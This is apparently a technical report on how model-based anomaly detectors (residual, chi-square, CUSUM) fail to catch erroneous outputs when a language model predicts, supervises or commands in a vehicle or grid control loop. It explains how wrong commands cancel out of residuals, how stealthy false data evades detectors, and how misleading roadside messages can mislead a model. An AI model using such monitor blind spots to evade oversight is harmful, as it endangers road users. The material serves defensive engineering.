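# Limits of model-based anomaly detection when a language model makes the predictions in a control loop

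## Control loops, anomaly detectors and the places a language model can occupy

In model-based anomaly detection, a computer compares a machine's behaviour with a model of its normal operation and raises an alarm when the difference grows too large. Operators of vehicles, power grids and factories use such detectors to catch failing sensors, worn parts and intruders who tamper with data. Engineers developed the method for machines that obey known equations and for controllers they wrote themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit neither description. They learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and, in many cases, images, and generate output that those patterns make likely. Researchers and some manufacturers now use them, or smaller models that learned from them, inside control loops, where a wrong answer can move the machine.

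### The parts of the loop

As an example, one car follows another on a motorway. Both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres apart, and the rear car has to keep that distance without help from its driver. A third car in the neighbouring lane may move into the gap.

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Here the plant is the rear car, with its mass, engine and brakes, and the gap in front of it. A radar measures the distance and the closing speed, wheel sensors measure the car's own speed, and cameras film the lanes and the other traffic. Because no reading is exact, the car acts on a steadier estimate from an observer, an algorithm that estimates the plant's state from its commands and measurements. Perhaps twenty times a second, the observer computes what the gap should be now from its previous estimate and the acceleration that the car has just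 commanded. It then compares this value with the radar reading and shifts the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The Kalman filter, the standard observer, sets the size of the shift by weighing the sensor's expected noise against the model's expected error.

The controller compares the estimate with the distance it has to keep and computes a command to accelerate or brake by a certain amount. The engine or brakes carry out the command, the gap changes, and the sensors measure again.

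This loop doesn't control the car in front, so the observer's model has to include an assumption about that car's motion, typically a constant speed with some random variation. The model usually leaves out the third car until it crosses the lane marking.

### What an anomaly detector watches

A controller acts on its estimate even when the data behind it are bad. If the radar reading sticks at 45 metres while the real gap shrinks, the car may hold its speed. An anomaly detector runs alongside the loop to catch such cases. According to *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), traditional methods assume that a system in normal operation conforms to a known model or a known statistical distribution. Detectors differ in which of the two they rely on.

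A residual detector compares each measurement with the value a model predicted for it. The difference is called the residual (unrelated to the "residual stream" inside a neural network). In normal driving the residuals are small and scatter around zero, because sensors are noisy and roads uneven. If the radar sticks while the rear car brakes, the predicted gap grows but the measured gap does not, so the residual climbs from cycle to cycle. The detector raises an alarm once the residual is larger than the model and its noise can explain. The developer needs equations for the plant and a figure for the noise, but the detector can then catch faults that nobody has seen before, provided they make measurements diverge from predictions. Engineers also use the residual to detect false data injection, an attack that replaces measurements with invented values.

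A distribution detector can work without equations of motion. Its developers record many hours of normal driving, fit a probability distribution to the signals, and set an alarm to sound when new data are improbable under that distribution. A four-metre gap at 108 km/h and full brake pressure with rising speed almost never occur in such recordings, so either would trigger the alarm. The detector can also cover signals that nobody has a formula for, such as camera images. However, it depends heavily on the recordings, and a harmless but unusual stretch of road can set it off. Some designs combine the two approaches by learning the distribution of the residuals.

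### Three places for a language model

A language model can predict what other road users will do. Yang and colleagues describe a model that forecasts lane changes or pedestrian crossings and returns text or a discrete label instead of the positions and speeds an older predictor would have returned. On the motorway, the model receives camera images or a written description of the scene and predicts that the third car will keep its lane. A conventional controller takes this prediction as an input and does not widen the gap.

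A language model can also set goals or limits for a conventional controller. Du and Chan (2026) call this role the supervisor in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September survey covering driving, robotics, power systems and communication networks. The model issues new settings every few seconds or minutes, and these stay in force until the next update while an inner loop runs at millisecond rates. In LanguageMPC, one of their examples, a language model's decisions adjust the parameters of a model predictive controller, which re-plans a short stretch of motion at every step. In the car-following case, the model might respond to heavy rain by increasing the desired gap from 45 to 75 metres, while the controller operates the pedals.

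The model can also issue the commands. A vision-language-action model takes images and instructions and outputs actions for a robot or vehicle. Many of the driving versions output a trajectory, meaning a planned path with a time attached to each point, which a simple controller then tracks. Such a trajectory counts as a command because it already determines whether the vehicle brakes or swerves. Du and Chan cite a test on a slower system, a greenhouse with live plants, in which variants of GPT-4o controlled the climate directly.

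Some teams use a language model only at design time, for example to write code for an industrial controller. Engineers can verify that code before the machine starts, and the control loop then runs ordinary software. This use therefore does not create the anomaly detection problems that this report covers.

### Where the models sit in 2026

Published control research mostly describes the supervisor's role. Road vehicles have moved closer to the command.

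Du and Chan conclude that across every domain they reviewed, the language model is "consistently assigned to a supervisory role". They give no count, and they also recommend this arrangement, so their conclusion is a preference as well as a finding. Elsewhere in the survey they acknowledge a growing body of vision-language-action models that already work inside the fast loop. Similarly, 19 of the 31 driving systems tabulated in *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) output a trajectory or a control signal. These are research systems, however, and only Talk2Drive, which turns spoken requests into driving code, is listed as tested on a real vehicle. The others were tested on datasets or in simulators.

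Among companies with vehicles on the road, Waymo, whose robotaxis carry no driver, gives the most detailed account. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that works beside a faster component for camera, lidar and radar data. Both feed a decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the vehicle. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route, even though the lanes may be clear. The car runs smaller "student" models trained to reproduce the output of a large one, a procedure called distillation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* treats the 2025 post as a description of the commercial fleet. Waymo's *10 AI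 Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the language model's contributions "hints" and says that such models are too slow for real-time control. The model's advice enters the same decoder that produces both the predictions and the trajectories, so the first and third places are hard to separate.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng has gone further towards giving the model direct command of the car. In March, XPENG (2026) presented VLA 2.0 as a single model that turns perception into driving decisions without an intermediate language step, and stated that it remains a supervised system. Whether a model without a language step still counts as a language model is partly a matter of naming. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to 22 September. 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026), published on 25 November,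 adds that a distilled version should reach the first cars with two Nvidia Orin-X chips in December and the rest in early 2027. The trade publication LeiTech describes a companion model that predicts six seconds ahead and infers, for instance, whether a vehicle in the adjacent lane will cut in, which is almost exactly the motorway example.

A system can also owe more to a language model than its name suggests. NVIDIA's announcement of driver assistance for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes an end-to-end AI system with a parallel safety system of classical design, and mentions no language model. NVIDIA also publishes Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models for driving. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), these serve as teachers for other models and do not run in the vehicle. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls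 out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that the newer Alpamayo 2 Super outputs manoeuvres such as yielding, changing lane or stopping, along with trajectories that a downstream planner can use. Developers can distil it into a smaller model for use in a car. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that a car contains no large language model, even though the small model driving it learned from one and may have picked up its mistakes.

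### Hallucination in a control loop

A hallucination is a well-formed, plausible model output that the facts or the model's inputs do not support. Most definitions come from question answering, where a reference answer exists. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024) extends the term to planning and control, counting any plausible output that conflicts with constraints, departs from the desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task. Sub-tasks proposed in planning must be feasible, and actions proposed in control must be possible. This broader definition also covers a plan that is merely inefficient. The narrower definition is better for judging a detector because it limits the search to unsupported outputs.

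A language model can make errors in each place in the loop. As a predictor, it might predict that the third car will keep its lane, although the images show a flashing indicator and a front wheel on the marking. As a supervisor, it might shorten the desired gap "because the road is dry" when its own input mentions rain. As the source of commands, it might brake for an object that does not exist. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, list such "ghost objects" and misread traffic signs among the risks of untested models, and phantom braking and sudden swerving among the consequences. In all three cases the output has the right format and an ordinary value, so a braking command of two metres per second squared looks the same whether or not there is something to brake for.

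The problem has persisted since the early models. In 2023 tests summarised in the 2024 review, GPT-4V had trouble recognising the state of a traffic light until the image zoomed in on it, and it added false details about other road users. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He had a commercial reason to say so, because Waymo sells an alternative to the purely end-to-end systems he was criticising, but Waymo's own vehicles also use the kind of model he said hallucinates.

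Other kinds of error can produce the same movement of the car. In a sensor fault, the input is false. A language model that receives a stuck radar value and reasons correctly from it has not hallucinated. In an attack, somebody causes the error on purpose. Yang and colleagues describe attackers who do not tamper with the sensors but send the model a coherent, misleading description of the scene through vehicle-to-vehicle or roadside messages. The resulting output can look exactly like a spontaneous hallucination, but an attacker can choose when it happens and repeat it.

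Ordinary forecast error is harder to distinguish from hallucination. Suppose the model predicts that the third car will keep its lane, and the car then swerves into the gap. The forecast was reasonable but wrong if the car had been driving straight with no indicator on, and a hallucination if the indicator was flashing. The difference depends on the evidence available to the model at the time, not on what happened afterwards. Both cases are mode-level errors, or wrong choices among distinct alternatives, unlike a forecast that puts the car half a metre too far to the left. A model that reports 95 per cent certainty on evidence that would justify 60 has also gone beyond its inputs, but there is no sharp line between overconfidence and hallucination.

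### The signals that reach the detector

A detector reacts only to the signals it receives. In the motorway example, the residual detector receives the radar distance, the car's own speed and the acceleration command. It does not receive the sentence "the third car will keep its lane", so it cannot check it. If the language model issued the acceleration command, its output would be one of the detector's inputs. The table shows how far the model's influence extends in each case.

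| Signal | Model predicts the third car's behaviour | Model sets the desired gap | Model issues commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar distance, own speed | only through the car's motion | only through the car's motion | only through the car's motion |
| Forecast for the third car | model output | no influence | often no separate signal |
| Desired gap | no influence | model output | often no separate signal |
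| Acceleration command | through the controller | through the controller | model output |

When the model affects a sensor reading only by changing the car's motion, the reading stays accurate. A working radar measures the true distance even if a hallucinated command produced it, but a signal that the model wrote is not guaranteed to be accurate.

A separate checking component does not remove the need to trace the signals. Waymo describes an independent onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, but its 2025 post also lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the decoder that the language model feeds. The layer may well have other inputs that the language model does not influence, but confirming that would take a wiring diagram or an interface specification, not just the word "independent". Anyone judging an existing detector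 should start with those documents and find out which signals the detector receives and which of them the language model has influenced.

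## What a residual detector must know in advance

Besides its signals, a residual detector depends on equations and numbers that its developers fixed before the car left the factory. The motorway example uses few enough of these to list them all.

### From the plant to the residual

Engineers describe a plant by its state, a list of numbers that, together with the commands and any disturbances, determines what the plant does next. For car-following, two numbers are enough: the gap to the car in front and the rate at which this gap grows. A linear model updates the state $x$ in fixed time steps, which the index $k$ counts:

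$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k) + v(k)$$

The vector $u$ holds the commands and $y$ the measurements. At ten steps a second (half the earlier frequency, to keep the numbers round), the matrix $A$ adds a tenth of the rate to the gap and leaves the rate unchanged. $B$ turns the commanded acceleration into a change of state. For example, braking at two metres per second squared for one step raises the rate by 0.2 metres per second and the gap by one centimetre. $C$ picks out the quantities the sensors measure. The radar measures both gap and rate, so here $C$ passes the state through unchanged. The random terms cover everything else. The process noise $w$ is mostly the front driver's use of the pedals, and $v$ is the radar's measurement noise.

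The observer runs the same equations without the noise and adds a correction:

$$\hat{x}(k+1) = A\,\hat{x}(k) + B\,u(k) + L\,r(k), \qquad r(k) = y(k) - C\,\hat{x}(k)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state, $r$ is the residual, and $L$ is the gain, which sets the size of the correction. A Kalman filter computes $L$ from the covariances of $w$ and $v$, which are matrices that describe the typical size of the noise in each component and how the components vary together.

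Suppose the observer estimates a steady gap of 45 metres, and the car then brakes at two metres per second squared for one step. The observer predicts a gap of 45.01 metres that grows at 0.20 metres per second. The radar measures 45.31 metres and 0.05 metres per second, so the residual is 0.30 metres in the gap and −0.15 metres per second in its growth rate.

Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's shows what the residual consists of. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the estimation error,

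$$e(k+1) = (A - LC)\,e(k) + w(k) - L\,v(k), \qquad r(k) = C\,e(k) + v(k)$$

The command cancels out of these equations because the plant and the observer receive the same one. This cancellation will matter when a language model issues the command. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derive the same equations with an added term for faulty or false sensor data. Without that term, the residual has zero mean and its covariance settles at a fixed matrix $\Sigma = CPC^{\top} + R$, where $P$ is the covariance of the estimation error and $R$ is the covariance of the measurement noise.

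### Setting the threshold

The chi-square test condenses the residual into one number and raises an alarm when this number exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$z(k) = r(k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r(k) > \alpha$$

If the components of the residual vary independently, $z$ is the sum of their squares after each component is divided by its standard deviation. With expected standard deviations of 0.30 metres and 0.15 metres per second, the residual above gives $z$ = 1 + 1 = 2. This is an ordinary value, because the average of $z$ in normal operation equals the number of measurements, here two.

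When the residual also follows a normal distribution, $z$ follows a chi-square distribution, and the designer can calculate the threshold from a tolerable false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, give the general formula. For two measurements it reduces to an exponential: the chance that a normal $z$ exceeds $\alpha$ is $e^{-\alpha/2}$. At 10 Hz the detector runs 36,000 tests an hour. One false alarm an hour therefore requires $e^{-\alpha/2} = 1/36{,}000$, so

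$$\alpha = 2\ln(36{,}000) \approx 21$$

To reach 21 on its own, the gap component would have to be off by about 4.6 standard deviations, or 1.4 metres.

Many designs use a simpler rule and set the threshold at a whole number of standard deviations. The survey *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) lists a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent for two standard deviations and 0.3 per cent for three. At ten tests a second, a threshold of three standard deviations produces about a hundred false alarms an hour. The survey labels the complementary figures, 95.4 and 99.7 per cent, as detection probabilities, but they are the shares of normal residuals that stay below the threshold. The chance of detecting a fault depends on its size, which the designer usually doesn't know.

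### What the calculation takes for granted

The promise of one false alarm an hour holds only if the developers know the following in advance:

1. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. A manufacturer can measure its own car's mass and brakes, but not the intentions of the driver in front. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee (2026), in *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems*, note that the dynamics of human-driven vehicles are generally unknown, and their simulations also fall back on nearly constant speed.
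2. The command that the plant actually carries out, with its timing. If the brakes reach their limit or another assistance system overrides the request, the observer computes with the wrong $u$, and the cancellation above no longer holds.
3. The covariances of $w$ and $v$, and the shape of their distributions. The chi-square formula needs noise that is normally distributed and independent from one step to the next.
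4. That all of this stays the same over time. A trailer changes $B$, and rain or dirt on the radar changes the covariance of $v$.

Even car-following fits several of these assumptions poorly. If the front car suddenly braked at eight metres per second squared, the rate would fall by 0.8 metres per second in one step. This drop is more than five standard deviations and raises $z$ to about 28, so the detector would report an anomaly although the radar is working perfectly. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2019) warn in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* that a car that discards a surprising but true reading may fail to react to the braking ahead. A designer can avoid these false alarms by assuming more process noise, but that enlarges $\Sigma$ and makes the detector less sensitive to real radar faults as well.

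Wang and colleagues use a filter that estimates the noise covariances while the car is driving, because engineers usually don't know them beforehand. They also found that when the car reacts to information that is a fraction of a second old, the residuals no longer centre on zero or follow a normal distribution, which makes the chi-square test unsuitable. They instead trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data from examples. It detected anomalies better than the chi-square test in their experiments, although longer delays still reduced its performance.

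If $\Sigma$ is wrong, the threshold gives the wrong false-alarm rate even if everything else is right. Suppose that rain doubles the true covariance of the residual while $\Sigma$ keeps its old value. The standard deviations grow by only 41 per cent, but the average $z$ doubles. The chance that $z$ exceeds the threshold of 21 rises from 1 in 36,000 to about 1 in 190, and the operator gets about 190 false alarms an hour. Doubling the threshold to 42 restores the old rate but makes faults harder to detect, as the table shows for a radar reading that suddenly jumps by 1.65 metres.

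| True covariance | Threshold | False alarms per hour | Chance that the first test catches the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| as assumed | 21 | 1 | 85% |
| twice the assumed value | 21 | 190 | 79% |
| twice the assumed value | 42 | 1 | 28% |

Most of the loss in sensitivity here comes from the higher threshold, and little comes from the noise itself. Later tests do not fully make up for a miss on the first one, because the estimate moves towards the false reading at every step, which shrinks the residual.

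### Adding up small deviations

A test that uses one residual at a time misses small, persistent deviations. A windowed detector instead averages $z$ over the last several steps. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sain, Adhikary and Dey, 2026) uses this variant in a real-time controller, again setting the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. In the motorway example, a threshold of only about 5.6 on a ten-step average gives one false alarm in 36,000 tests. A fault that raises the typical $z$ from 2 to 6 would rarely push $z$ to the single-test threshold of 21, but after a second it brings the average above 5.6.

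The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total $S$, adds each new $z$, subtracts a constant $b$ and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S(k) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(k-1) + z(k) - b\bigr)$$

An alarm sounds when $S$ crosses its own threshold, and the total then resets to zero. Murguia and Ruths prove that $b$ must exceed the number of measurements to keep the total from growing without bound in normal operation. With two measurements and $b = 3$, the total loses one unit per step on average and keeps returning to zero. A fault that raises the average $z$ to 4 makes the total gain one unit per step on average, which eventually triggers the alarm. For this reason, *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) recommends the method against small, persistent deviations. Designers tune it by the average run length, the mean number of tests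 between false alarms, which is the inverse of the false-alarm rate.

The added sensitivity applies to model errors too. The rain that doubled the covariance also raises the average $z$ from 2 to 4, so the sum climbs towards an alarm even when there is no fault. Murguia and Ruths make the same point about values of $b$ just above the minimum, which make the detector sensitive both to faults and to small errors in the description of the residual. Anyone who inherits a CUSUM detector therefore needs to know how well its developers measured the normal residual, and in what weather conditions.

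### Disturbances that leave no trace

So far a missed fault has been a matter of size and noise. Some disturbances escape even when the model is exact and the sensors have no noise at all. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove where this boundary lies for linear systems. Let $y(x_0, d, t)$ be the output at time $t$ when the plant starts in state $x_0$ and a disturbance $d$ acts on it. The disturbance is undetectable if and only if there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

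$$y(x_1, d, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

The disturbed plant produces exactly the output that an undisturbed plant could have produced from a different starting state. The result concerns deliberate attacks, but the proof does not depend on intent, and the same equations describe ordinary failures such as a broken sensor.

One such case in the motorway example is a radar that has read two metres too long since the observer started. At a true gap of 45 metres it returns 47, and when the gap shrinks to 40 it returns 42. A faultless radar on a car that started two metres further back would give the same readings and rates, and lead to the same commands. The residual therefore looks normal while the car follows two metres too closely.

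No algorithm can find this fault in the same signals. Any detector, whether a chi-square test or a large neural network, computes its alarm from the record of commands and measurements, so if two situations produce the same record, it raises an alarm in both or in neither. Raising it in both would catch the fault but also give a false alarm on the healthy car. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that an undetectable disturbance stays undetectable even when the monitor adds a test signal that the attacker doesn't know, because in a linear system the response to that signal is the same in both situations. Noise also hides disturbances that resemble it.

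The practical solutions give the detector more information. One is to add a lidar that measures the gap independently, because its readings would differ from the radar's by two metres and an ordinary comparison would reveal the error. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee's method depends on this kind of information, since it requires at least one trustworthy sensor for every vehicle it tracks. The other option is to narrow what counts as normal. If the developers know that the gap was 45 metres at the start, the detector can flag a first reading of 47.

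*Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (Anguluri, 2026) studies brief faults and shows how much harder they are to detect without this second kind of knowledge, the starting state. The detector can see only the part of a fault that no starting state could imitate. The paper's simplest example is a plant that holds a constant level until a fault shifts it, measured 100 times. If the shift comes after six measurements, only 6 per cent of the fault's squared size is visible, because six noisy readings give only a rough estimate of the original level. To be equally detectable, the shift has to be about four times as large as it would if the level were known. If it comes after 51 measurements, it has to be 1.4 times as large.

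The choice of algorithm matters within the visible part. Anguluri compared the chi-square test with one that searches for a single brief fault. For a fault halfway through the record, the chi-square test needed a signal about 1.8 times as large, because it tests for every possible deviation rather than one shape. But assumed knowledge can be wrong. A test that assumed a starting state of zero raised an alarm in nearly every fault-free trial when the true starting state was far enough from zero. The Kalman filter has a milder form of this problem, since its false-alarm rate holds only if the starting state follows the distribution the designer assumed.

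Security researchers have known this problem for years as stealthy false data, which keep the residual within its normal range while the estimate moves away from the truth. Murguia and Ruths calculate how far an attacker could shift the estimate without changing the detector's alarm rate, and redesign the observer to reduce that distance. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (Escudero, Chong and colleagues, 2023) monitors the command instead. It computes which commands are compatible with a plant that stays within safe states, and raises an alarm when the actual command is not one of them. The paper tests this method in simulation on a three-tank system. The method can detect more than the residual test because it also uses a description of the safe states.

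### Where residual detectors work well

Most sensor faults contradict the equations. Wang and colleagues list sudden spikes, increased noise, constant offsets, gradual drift and missing data. A spike appears in the residual at full size in the step when it occurs. Increased noise raises the average $z$ for as long as it lasts, so a window or a cumulative sum is well suited to detecting it. An offset is easiest to detect when it begins, before the estimate shifts to match it. Drift is the hardest to detect. If the error in the radar's distance reading grows by two centimetres per second, the reading is off by 1.2 metres after a minute, but it disagrees with the measured rate by only 0.02 metres per second, far less than the noise of 0.15.

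The detector can also keep a short sensor failure from interrupting control. *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* (2020) combines a chi-square test with a car-following model and a form of Kalman filter. Readings that pass the test correct the estimate. When a reading fails the test, the system recovers the signal from the model's prediction.

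Actuator faults show up in the residual because the observer receives a command that the plant doesn't carry out. If the controller requests braking at four metres per second squared and worn brakes deliver two, each step adds 0.2 metres per second to the difference between the predicted and the true rate, which is more than the residual's standard deviation of 0.15. A cumulative sum reaches its threshold even if the observer corrects its estimate fully at every step. Identifying the cause of a fault is harder than detecting the fault. In a simulation of two connected masses, Anguluri detected 95 per cent of the faults that occurred at one point in the record but identified the right input in only 72 per cent of the trials.

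In theory, a filter can detect any fault outside the undetectable set if the model is exact and the starting state is known. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo construct such a filter in the second part of *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012). Its residual is zero at all times if and only if no such fault is present. If the starting state is unknown, the filter needs time to settle and may miss some faults that fade at least as quickly as it settles. With noise and model error, the guarantee is again only statistical, and the detector needs a threshold to separate faults from other causes of a nonzero residual.

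That threshold can allow for moderate model error. *BattBee* (2025), a method for detecting internal short circuits in lithium-ion batteries before they overheat, raises its threshold slightly above the calculated value and then takes the highest of several candidates, accepting some loss of sensitivity for fewer false alarms. Distributionally robust design is more systematic, setting the detector for a family of noise distributions instead of a single one. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) treats the choice as a compromise because uncertain disturbances cause both false alarms and missed faults. The threshold can also vary with the situation. If the car's load changes its braking response by up to 10 per cent, the possible prediction error grows with the braking command, so the designer can raise the threshold during hard braking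 and keep it low otherwise.

All of these margins are valid only if the real system stays within a known distance of what one set of equations predicts. If the third car moves into the gap and the radar locks on to it at 20 metres, the measured distance drops by 25 metres in one step, more than 80 standard deviations. A threshold wide enough to accept this would also accept almost any radar fault. The system has to detect that it is following a different car and start a new estimate.

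## Following a wrong output through the residual

When a car cuts in, the radar reading changes within one cycle and the residual jumps. A language model can make a mistake about that car seconds earlier, while every reading is still ordinary. Yang and colleagues argue that language models often make mode-level errors, such as predicting "keeps its lane" instead of "changes lane", and that these may not cause an immediate anomaly in the residual. They add that later modules, which work with positions and speeds, may also fail to detect a misreading of the scene.

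Their article, published in April 2026, is a short commentary without experiments, but the observer's equations are enough to test its argument. The result depends on whether the wrong output is a command, a forecast or a statement about the present.

### A wrong command

Suppose a language model issues the acceleration commands for the rear car. Both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 40 metres apart, the correct distance. The model then commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared for four seconds, although nothing in its input justifies it.

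The car carries out the command, and the observer receives the same one, so the command cancels from the error equation, as mentioned earlier. Writing out the subtraction shows where:

$$\begin{aligned} e(k+1) &= \bigl[A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k)\bigr] - \bigl[A\,\hat{x}(k) + B\,u(k) + L\,r(k)\bigr] \\ &= (A - LC)\,e(k) + w(k) - L\,v(k) \end{aligned}$$

The term $B\,u(k)$ appears once in each bracket and cancels, so the residual does not depend on the command. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same result in continuous time. Its equations for the error and the residual contain disturbances, sensor noise and false sensor data, but no command. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) shows that, without noise, the residual goes to zero whenever there is no fault and the observer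 is stable.

On the motorway, the gap shrinks to 39.5 metres after one second, 38 after two and 32 after four. The observer predicts each of these values because it computes how an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared changes the gap. If the radar reads 32.3 metres after four seconds, the residual is 0.3 metres, an ordinary value. The chi-square statistic $z$ still averages 2, as in faultless driving. But by then the rear car is 4 metres per second faster than the one in front, and if neither car changes speed, they will collide eight seconds later.

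A separate alarm for short following distances would sound before then, because the radar measures the gap correctly. The residual measures only whether the car moved as its equations predict for the command it received.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2021) prove the general result behind this for attacks in *Application of the unified control and detection framework*. Without noise, an observer-based detector misses an attack if and only if the recorded commands and measurements fit the plant's equations. Pasqualetti and colleagues have a similar undetectability result. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the plant to construct such a record, but a mistaken language model can produce one without it, because the real car carries out the model's command and a working radar measures the result.

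*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) tests a chain of three learned agents on a simulated power grid: a forecaster, an estimator of the grid's voltages, and a dispatcher that controls batteries and curtails wind and solar output. The first two are small conventional neural networks, and the dispatcher is a very small language model with 0.83 million parameters. In the worst reported case, a unit or scale error planted in one dispatcher message raised the highest voltage to 1.067 times its nominal value. The voltage exceeded the limit of 1.05 at seven points of the grid, although no measurement was faulty and no agent reported an error.

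The derivation is not specific to language models. A mistake by a human driver or a badly tuned conventional controller cancels out of the residual in the same way. But engineers can analyse a conventional control law before the car leaves the factory, and calculate afterwards what it should have commanded.

### When the command reappears in the residual

The cancellation requires the plant and the observer to use the same matrix $B$. If the true matrix differs from the observer's by $\Delta B$, the subtraction leaves a remainder:

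$$e(k+1) = (A - LC)\,e(k) + \Delta B\,u(k) + w(k) - L\,v(k)$$

*Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) covers a more general case, in which all the plant's matrices fluctuate around the values that the observer uses. The residual then depends on the state as well as on the command.

When the model is imperfect, a detector can raise an alarm during a correct command and miss a wrong one. Suppose a trailer that the model doesn't account for reduces the car's response to every command by 10 per cent, and the observer corrects a fifth of its error in the closing speed at each step. For the mistaken acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the mismatch adds 0.01 metres per second to the error at every step, and the error settles at 0.05 metres per second. This is a third of the residual's standard deviation of 0.15 and raises the average $z$ from 2 to about 2.1.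 If the car instead brakes, correctly, at 8 metres per second squared to avoid an accident, the error settles at 0.40 metres per second and the average $z$ rises to about 9. A cumulative-sum detector with $b = 3$ would soon raise an alarm during the emergency braking and would raise none during the mistaken acceleration.

The remainder $\Delta B\,u$ depends on the size of the command, whether or not the command was right. Raising the threshold during hard braking also keeps this remainder from causing alarms. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) scales the threshold with the size of the recorded measurements as well as the commands.

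Some observers also adapt to the mismatch. The observer in *Input Influence Matrix Design for MIMO Discrete-Time Ultra-Local Model* (2022) estimates the part of the dynamics that its simple model omits. A wrong input matrix disturbs that estimate only through the change in $\Delta B\,u$ from one step to the next. A steady wrong command would therefore disturb the estimate only when it starts and when it stops.

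Nonlinear plants are another exception. The effect of a command may depend on the state, for instance when an engine at full power accelerates the car less at higher speed. The observer then calculates the effect from its estimate of the state. According to *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026), this leaves a term $\bigl(\beta(x) - \beta(\hat{x})\bigr)u$, where $\beta$ describes the effect of a command in a given state. The term vanishes as the estimate approaches the true state. If the effect is inversely proportional to speed and the estimate is off by 0.1 metres per second at 30 metres per second, the calculated effect is wrong by a third of one per cent. For the mistaken acceleration, that is an error of 0.0003 metres per second per step, hundreds of times smaller than the noise.

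The command can cancel out of the residual even when the model is nonlinear. *Residual-Based Detection of Attacks in Cyber-Physical Inverter-Based Microgrids* (Intriago, Liberati and colleagues, 2023) models each generator of a small power grid with 15 state variables and a nonlinear term $f(x)$, but the inputs enter linearly as $Bu$. Subtracting an observer with the same structure cancels $Bu$ and leaves $f(x) - f(\hat{x})$. The inputs include the setpoints for frequency and voltage, which a supervising language model would be likely to change. A wrong setpoint would also cancel if the observer received it.

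A command also affects the residual if the actuators do not carry it out, as with the worn brakes described earlier. In *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation* (2013), the error equation contains a term proportional to $(\Delta - I)\,u$, where the matrix $\Delta$ describes the effectiveness of each actuator. When all the actuators work fully, $\Delta$ equals the identity matrix $I$ and the term is zero for every command. A command to accelerate at 6 metres per second squared can therefore set off the alarm if the engine can deliver only 2.5, whereas a plausible mistake stays within what the car can do.

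### A twin of the controller

A wrong command can sometimes be detected from the controller's equations, though not from the plant's. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the controller's equations to protect a controller that communicates with its plant over a network. An ordinary residual detector runs beside the controller. A second detector, at the plant, contains a twin of the controller that computes its own command $\hat{u}$ from the plant's output. This detector applies a chi-square test to the difference between $\hat{u}$ and the command that arrives.

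This was tested on a simulated drone. From the 200th step onwards, a false signal was added to the commands and the measurements were altered to hide its effect. Only the detector with the twin responded. A fault in the drone itself triggered only the ordinary detector, so comparing the two detectors can distinguish an attack from a fault. This was harder when the attack replayed old measurements, because the replay hid a simultaneous fault from the ordinary detector.

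The simplest form of this comparison appears in Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*:

$$r_u = u - F\hat{x}$$

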